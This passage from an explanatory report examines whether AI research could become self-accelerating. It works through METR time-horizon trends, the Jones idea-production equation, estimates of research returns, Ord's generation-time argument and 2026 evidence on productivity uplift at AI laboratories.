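One explanation is that algorithms have recently improved faster than those estimates suggest. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Developers scaled it up rapidly from 2024, and it raised capabilities while using only a fraction of their training compute. Another explanation is that each OOM now lengthens the horizon by more than it did for the models behind the 0.454 figure. A horizon of one work-year would then be only 2.6 to 3.9 OOMs away. As before, estimates of the distance and the speed must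 use the same assumption.

Whitfill and colleagues mainly studied how slower growth in compute would affect the horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Since the horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, and companies keep hiring them at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate still falls by about 45%.

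OpenAI's own spending projections have compute growth slowing from about 2028. In that case, the 50% horizon would reach one work-month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than if the trend continued. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown.

These dates extrapolate the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins, and only later milestones would be delayed. The model also assumes that compute for experiments, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out the feedback loop, because AI researchers couldn't speed up algorithmic progress however capable they were.

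### Whether the trend will hold

*METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could multiply the compute for reinforcement learning cheaply only while it made up a small part of their budgets. If the four-month pace lasts one more year and then returns to seven months, the seven doublings needed to reach a work-year will take 40 months.

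The trend could also steepen. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, and AI may speed up the research itself. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. Seven doublings then take 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The same starting point can therefore lead to either a work-year horizon or an unlimited one within 40 months, depending on how the doubling time changes. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet, although METR also changed its tasks.

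Errors in measuring the horizon itself matter less. METR (2026) estimated in March that uncertainty about task lengths might have inflated frontier models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for it could lower them by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction delays every milestone by two months and a 60% reduction by about five.

Developers may also have trained their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range that determined the horizons of 2025 models. The topics of these tasks were public, so a laboratory could have trained on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. A reader of the post replied that this casts doubt on individual horizons but hardly explains a six-year trend that other datasets also show.

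### Reliability and real research

A 50% success rate is a low standard for replacing a researcher. A second attempt may not help when the first fails, since GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A system that often fails can still save a lot of time if someone can quickly check its results, as with much code. But checking a research finding may take as long as producing it, so the 80% columns of the table are probably a better guide, and even they may be too lenient. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks.

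METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they come with full instructions and a program can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving at a similar rate on them as on the less messy ones. The field matters even more. METR (2026) notes that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

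The people who set the human times were new to each problem. On issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours may therefore take an experienced employee one to three hours.

OpenAI's internal data suggest a gap of about that size. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in October 2026 agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on real research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart vastly overstate what AI can do in a laboratory.

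A lower starting point alone would only delay the dates. Going from 3 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings, or a little over a year. Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly, at least at 80% success between June and October. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had in March on two-to-four-hour tasks, of which they finished 23%. The horizon on this work therefore seems to have more than doubled in seven months. If it doubles every six months from now on, it will reach a work-year in about 56 months, twice as long as the benchmark calculation suggests.

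### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

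The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When the Princeton-led team surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

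The agents showed poor judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research design. Nearly all of these failures recurred in a second test on one of the questions, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it.

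Time horizons would have predicted the rejections, because on METR's curve a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours has only about a 5% chance of completing a 500-hour project. But a single number can't show that the agents completed a large amount of engineering yet could not decide when to abandon an idea. Further doublings of the time horizon on software tasks might also improve that judgement, or might mostly produce agents that run bad experiments faster.

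METR's November suite included work of this kind, in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By contrast, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

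Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined measures, such as the speed of a training run, agents that fail this test could still accelerate AI research considerably.

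## When the loop sustains itself

When the stock of chips is fixed, AI research accelerates itself only if each improvement gives a laboratory enough extra AI researchers to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists had an equation for this comparison long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The Jones equation

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

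dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Usually λ is smaller, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its progress.

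The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology,

growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is above zero, a fixed staff raises A by a smaller percentage each year. With β equal to 1, for example, the staff might raise A from 1 to 2 in the first year, from 2 to 3 in the second and from 3 to 4 in the third, which is growth of 100%, then 50%, then 33%.

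To keep the growth rate constant, the laboratory has to hire fast enough for L^λ to keep up with A^β. This requires

growth of A ÷ growth of L = λ ÷ β.

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the number of researchers doubles. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research, before AI has automated any of it.

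Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives, again up to a constant,

growth rate = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is smaller, it slows down.

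The assumption that L is proportional to A is safest when A measures how efficiently a model runs. Existing estimates of r are instead based on how efficiently developers can train a model, and more efficient training gives a laboratory a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

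### Three cases by hand

Take λ as 1, so that r is 1 ÷ β and there is no duplication of effort. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. For r = 0.7 this is

2^(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.7.

The laboratory has 2.7 times as much work to do and twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the next doubling takes 2.7 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.35 times as long. For r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the next doubling takes the same time. For r = 1.5, the work grows only 1.59-fold, so the next doubling takes 79% as long. The table starts all three cases with a six-month doubling.

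| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 59 months | 30 months | 20 months |

If r stayed at 1.5 forever, algorithmic efficiency would double infinitely many times in 29 months and become infinite. No real process does this, so either r falls or the equation stops applying.

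Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a fully automated laboratory that first doubles its efficiency in one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises about 30-fold (1.5 OOMs) in a bit under a year, which is about as fast as effective compute grows now with new chips included. The slowdown becomes obvious only in later years.

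### Estimates of r

Bloom, Jones and two co-authors studied other industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research to sustain the same rate of progress. This shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1, because technology may still have grown faster than the research effort behind it.

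Computer chips are the best example of this. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that, over the history of computing, each doubling of cumulative research spending has doubled computing per dollar about seven times. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the estimate is about five times. These figures may be somewhat too high, and they include spending on equipment as well as people, which makes r higher than it would be for labour alone. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which implies an r below 1.

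*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives estimates for software, measuring research effort by the number of researchers in a field. According to Forethought, the central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is below 1 for computer chess and far above 1 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these fields to current AI, but its range extends below 1.

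Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted the distinct authors who had published in each subfield. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues report, are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes an r below 1.

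Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort. They take a weighted average of the growth in human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, with each input's share of spending as its weight. Because the numbers of researchers and chips have both roughly tripled each year, they assume that research effort has tripled too. If algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, r is

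ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1.

This estimate depends on the disputed yearly gain from algorithms. With the same growth in effort, r would be about 0.8 if the gain were 2.5 times a year, 1.6 if it were six times, and 2.1 if it were ten times, which is Anson Ho's best guess.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of research effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
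| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | Number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Number of researchers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | Authors of papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI training as a whole | 1 | Researchers and compute, weighted by spending | Cunningham and colleagues |
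| Algorithms in general | 4 | US programmers and computer science degrees | Forethought |

The estimate in the last row is the weakest. Forethought divides the median efficiency gain for algorithms working on large datasets, 28% a year, by the growth in programming jobs and degrees, 7% a year. Eth and Davidson say readers should take the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

Their overall estimate also depends heavily on judgement. They raise r by up to a factor of two because existing estimates leave out post-training and faster ways of running models, and by perhaps another factor of two because they leave out new capabilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while researchers were getting more chips, which would not be true of a laboratory with a fixed stock. Any one of these guesses could move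 r from one side of 1 to the other.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

Chan and colleagues agree that growing compute probably biases historical estimates upwards. If larger computers made some of the new algorithms useful, as Gundlach's experiments suggest for the Transformer, counting only researchers overstates their contribution, because some of the gains came from chips. The need for compute to run experiments is a related limit.

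The true value of r could also be higher than the estimates, because the model treats better AI as a larger number of equal researchers. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, improvements in capability would add more to research effort than the model assumes.

Counting authors can bias r in either direction. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed to its progress, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. The choice of definition matters only if the narrow and broad groups grew at different rates, because r depends only on growth rates. A fashionable field, for example, may attract newcomers much faster than the older fields it borrows from.

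A more basic worry is that economists have tested these equations on technologies that grow by a few per cent a year, with gradual changes in the number of researchers. Full automation could increase research labour very suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, while a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If AI researchers were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than current models, this would be enough for

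10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million

of them, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

If λ were close to 1, progress would become thousands of times faster almost immediately. Forethought guesses that the speed-up would be far smaller, and that the doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two. Even if research labour increased only 100-fold, this speed-up of three to six times would imply a λ of only 0.24 to 0.39. With β near 1, r would be far below 1. A gradual expansion may involve less duplication than a sudden one, and the guess may partly allow for a shortage of chips. Still, it is hard to believe both that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress so little and that further doublings would have the full effect found in historical data.

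### From today's pace to ten times faster

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if they continued to hold after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after

log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings.

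They round this up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the roughly sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for recent models. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is conservative in that it starts from the current pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers start work. However, it assumes that no other bottleneck appears and that r stays the same through nine doublings of efficiency. That is a gain of more than 500-fold, or 2.7 OOMs, all of which would have to come from software.

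The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers raises progress by a factor of 2.6, but researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which should keep the factor below two. Jones limits λ to at most 1. If λ is 1 and r keeps its average value of 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after 12 doublings, which take about 23 months. The acceleration is slower but still large, so the result depends much more on r staying above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

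In the original version, efficiency becomes infinite less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Efficiency can't be infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, and it may do so even before progress is ten times faster.

### Acceleration before full automation

So far the calculation has assumed that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to laboratories where people still do part of the work. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each input to each output it helps produce. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, so if 1% more of an input raises the output by 0.5%, the strength is 0.5.

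Algorithmic efficiency, A, affects its own rate of improvement, dA/dt, along two paths. The direct path is the effect of past improvements on the difficulty of new ones, and its strength in the Jones equation is 1 − β. Along the other path, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and so leads to more improvements. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength is the sum over all paths.

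Acceleration requires a total above 1. If A is 1% higher and dA/dt is more than 1% higher as a result, then dA/dt has risen relative to A, which means that the growth rate has increased. For a β above zero, the condition can also take the form

r × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1,

where each response is an elasticity.

For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.8, so that r is 1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by 0.3%. The product is

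1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.6,

and progress slows down if human labour and compute stay fixed. If AI becomes more useful, so that a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by more than 0.5%, the product exceeds 1 and progress accelerates. The scale used for capabilities doesn't affect the answer, because a scale that doubles the last number in the product halves the one before it.

Davidson's simplified equation for research effort, L^(1−f) × C^f, shows what this could mean for partial automation. There f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If the amount of AI labour, C, is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, 1% more efficiency adds f% to research effort, and the condition becomes

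r × f > 1.

With an r of 1.9, acceleration could begin once AI had automated 53% of research tasks. With an r of 1.2, AI would have to automate 83%, and with an r below 1, even full automation would not be enough. These thresholds assume that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour fairly easily. If a few human tasks hold up everything else, research effort responds less to AI than the share of tasks automated suggests, and acceleration starts later.

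This condition describes only the software loop, and counting the economic loops as well would make acceleration easier to achieve.

### How an acceleration can end

The elasticities describe the effect of a small change at one moment. They can change as AI improves, so a laboratory may meet the condition for a year and then stop meeting it.

Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, where AI helps to improve only one of them. Suppose each process needs 50 units of compute. A tenfold improvement in the efficiency of the first process lowers the total from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. A second tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 50.5, a gain of 9%, because the first process was already using just 5 of the 55 units. Progress slows unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

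Physical limits must also eventually bring r below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The condition can also start to hold after failing for years. If AI takes over more research tasks, each gain in capabilities increases research effort more. A product below 1 this year therefore doesn't rule out acceleration next year, and an extrapolation has to account for changes in each of the three terms.

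Algorithmic efficiency may also accelerate without capabilities accelerating. This would happen if each further gain in efficiency raised capabilities by less than the last, for example because models lacked the data to learn a particular kind of work.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the Jones equation with full automation, progress that accelerates always reaches infinity in finite time, as in the case where r is 1.5. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this is partly an artefact of the equation, which always makes dA/dt proportional to A raised to some power. (He uses r for that power, which is 1 + λ − β, so his r is not the ratio λ ÷ β.)

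His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A.

The growth rate is log A, which rises as A grows, so A grows faster than exponentially. However, it does not become infinite in a finite time. This equation could arise, for example, if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each becomes slightly more productive as the others publish more, with productivity proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

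With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Under A × log A, the doubling times also shrink, but by smaller and smaller percentages, and their total has no limit. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the next four take about 3.5, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6 months under A × log A. These five doublings take less than 16 months in total, compared with 20 months when r is 1.5. But the r = 1.5 curve reaches infinity 29 months after the start, when A × log A has completed only about 28 doublings.

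Someone who measured only the first few doublings could easily choose the wrong equation, so Ord regards an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Whether a curve has a vertical asymptote depends on its whole course, and measurements cover only a short stretch. For example, if a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if the same pattern continued.

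### The time each generation takes

Ord's stronger objection is about how long one trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. The Jones equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement in algorithms immediately produced better AI researchers. In practice, an AI system has to find the improvement, and the laboratory may have to train a new model to benefit from it.

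Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also builds in steps, because the volume jumps each time the sound returns to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, each step takes about a tenth of a second. When the microphone is close, the steps are too short for most listeners to notice and an equation for continuous feedback works well, but some of the steps in AI research take months.

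If every generation of AI takes at least one month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each improves AI by a finite amount, so AI is still finitely capable at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. For progress to reach infinity in finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. But if the second takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long, the fourth 1/4 as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

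The size of the improvement in each generation matters little for this question. It can even shrink, as long as the total improvement grows without limit. So a falling doubling time isn't enough. A laboratory that trained one model a month, each a larger improvement than the last, could bring its doubling time close to zero without shortening a generation.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are very fast, such as an AI system rewriting the software through which it uses its tools, but they change only a small part of what makes the system good at research and would soon run out of improvements. Slower loops require a new model or a new generation of chip-making machines. He considers it plausible that progress first accelerates as automation shortens the generations, then continues at a fast but constant exponential rate once they can't get any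 shorter, and finally levels off.

This makes infinite growth less likely in the models but does much less to rule out rapid progress. Twelve generations in a year, each three times as good as the last, would improve AI about 500,000-fold. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without self-sustaining acceleration, since a laboratory working steadily at ten times the human pace would make a decade of progress every year.

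The measure of progress can also cause confusion, because the same improvement can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. For example, a chess program's rating rises in a straight line if its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A measure can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain type of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

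Because generation time matters so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

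## How strong the loop is in 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to fill in the three numbers whose product has to exceed 1. They set the return to research at 1 and used the ECI slope of 6.5 for the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. Nobody has measured the remaining number, the response of research effort to capabilities, but the other two determine how large it must be:

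1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic would have met this condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

### What a point has added so far

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate for the past year and a half. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, so the calculation starts from an uplift of 1. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks, put the uplift that its staff reported at about 4. Spread over the 16 points from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, this gives

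4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Even if it is right, the loop was too weak over this period to sustain itself.

The calculation combines figures for two models, because staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point distance is for Opus 4.8. If the right distance were 14 points, the result would be 10%, and if it were 20 points, 7%, both below 15%. The uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold to average 15% over 16 points.

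With a return to research of 1, research effort must rise at least tenfold per OOM to keep progress from slowing. (The 15% is a continuous rate, which compounds to a factor of ten over the 15 ECI points in an OOM.) The evidence supports at most a fourfold rise over 16 points, or 3.7-fold per OOM. If Anthropic stopped hiring and buying chips and then gained one OOM from better algorithms alone, its algorithms would afterwards improve at a bit under 40% of their earlier pace, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery.

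This condition depends on how much the next increase in capability adds to research. That amount could pass the threshold after half an order of magnitude, after five, or never. Estimating how many orders of magnitude remain would require knowing how the contribution of each point of capability changes as AI improves, and nobody has measured that.

The latest contribution per point may also be above the threshold even though the average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the contribution to have risen over time, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If it rose in a straight line from zero in February 2025, it would have to end at about 17%, slightly above the threshold, to average 9% over the 16 points. If the true uplift was 2 instead of 4, the contribution would end at about 9%. Whether the loop was already strong enough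 in the first half of 2026 therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the reports of a fourfold uplift are.

### Reported uplift and measured uplift

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

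These numbers come partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed them and treats them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who finishes a week's coding in a day may spend the rest of the week waiting for an experiment. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind.

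People outside the leading laboratories report smaller gains from AI tools. METR's *Featured Research* summarises an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that even this gain is so large.

Controlled studies avoid the problem of self-reports, but they lag behind the technology. The best-known one, by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR in 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. It tested tools from early 2025, and Anthropic's staff now use very different ones. The result gives good reason to distrust estimates of uplift based only on how fast people feel they work, but it is a poor guide to how much Mythos helps a researcher at Anthropic. An experiment that gave some teams in a lab a better model than others would come close to measuring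 that uplift. Cunningham and colleagues list its results among the data they would most like to have.

Counting code is another way around self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. A simple model shows why this is plausible. If coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much of it raises the total by

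8^(1/3) = 2.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is the obvious assumption to question. AI agents can write wordy code, and METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed automatic tests. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude, but no other person, checked his mathematics.

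### What the laboratories report about automation

In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of AI research and development tasks. The company, with help from its models, rated the share that Claude leads at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude completes none of the tasks autonomously.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report mixed results on longer tasks. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, where a program can score every attempt, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

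OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less in January, and it could still be small now. But the increase does show that the company values the agents much more than it did six months earlier.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next model adds to research effort, which none of these figures measures. The share of work that AI does today doesn't determine that amount. In a laboratory where Claude leads a quarter of the work, the next model could add 20% to research effort, or 2%.

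### Working backwards from research budgets

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the missing number, which uses spending instead of surveys. A better model can replace a larger number of worse ones. They write the effective number of AI researchers as

N = K × C^γ,

where K is the compute that runs them, C is capabilities, and γ (gamma) is how much better AI is worth compared with more AI. Estimates of how developers can trade training compute against running a model for longer imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. One more ECI point is then worth as much as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

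How much this adds to total research effort depends on how important AI researchers are in the laboratory. If the laboratory divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending indicates its importance. For example, if 10% of the budget runs AI researchers, 1% more of them adds about 0.1% to research effort. The missing number is then γ × S_K, where S_K is the share of the research budget that the laboratory spends on running AI researchers. To meet the condition, this share must exceed

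0.154 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 51%

at the higher value of γ. At the lower value it would have to exceed 103%, which is impossible.

Even 51% of the research budget is a lot to spend on running AI researchers. In data collected by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries still took a third of the research budget, spending 51% on running AI researchers would leave about a sixth for experiments and everything else. No laboratory publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

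Under the same formula, the staff survey's 9% uplift per point would correspond to a laboratory that spent 29% to 58% of its research budget on running AI researchers. Coding agents were a minor expense for most of the period, so either the survey's fourfold uplift is too high or the budget method underestimates the effect of better AI.

There are also good reasons to doubt the budget method. A company that multiplies its agents' share of compute by 100 in six months was probably giving them too little before, in which case the share understates their contribution. The estimate of γ is out of date, and it is a ratio of results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The formula also assumes that enough weaker models can replace a better one. If a better model has research ideas that no number of weaker models would have, γ should be higher.

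A laboratory can't strengthen the loop just by spending more on agents, at least not on those METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements for less than that, but after a few thousand dollars per run they found almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the agents quickly use up the easy improvements. They therefore also doubt that a further loop, in which AI makes itself cheaper to run and the laboratory runs more of it, currently adds much. Their 15% threshold excludes that loop.

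### Naam's estimate

In a September 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than the factor of less than two between 9% and 15%. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects it to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this leads to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

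A gap as wide as Naam's can also come out of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. They note that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks, because people's work is only one of the inputs. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, in line with its share of costs, then quadrupling it raises research effort by only

4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times.

Over 16 ECI points, that is 3% per point, about a fifth of the 15% threshold for the loop. The table shows the same calculation for lower uplifts, with the 16 points and the threshold unchanged.

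| Uplift since February 2025 | Factor by which the loop must strengthen, if uplift applies to all research effort | The same, if labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic staff, April 2026) | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2× (upper figure from the survey of technical workers) | 3.6 | 11 |
| 1.4× (lower figure from the same survey) | 7 | 22 |

Five to ten is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence from the first half of 2026 for someone who thinks that chips matter as much as people or that staff exaggerate. The first column is reasonable too if AI also helps a laboratory get more out of its chips, for instance by choosing better experiments.

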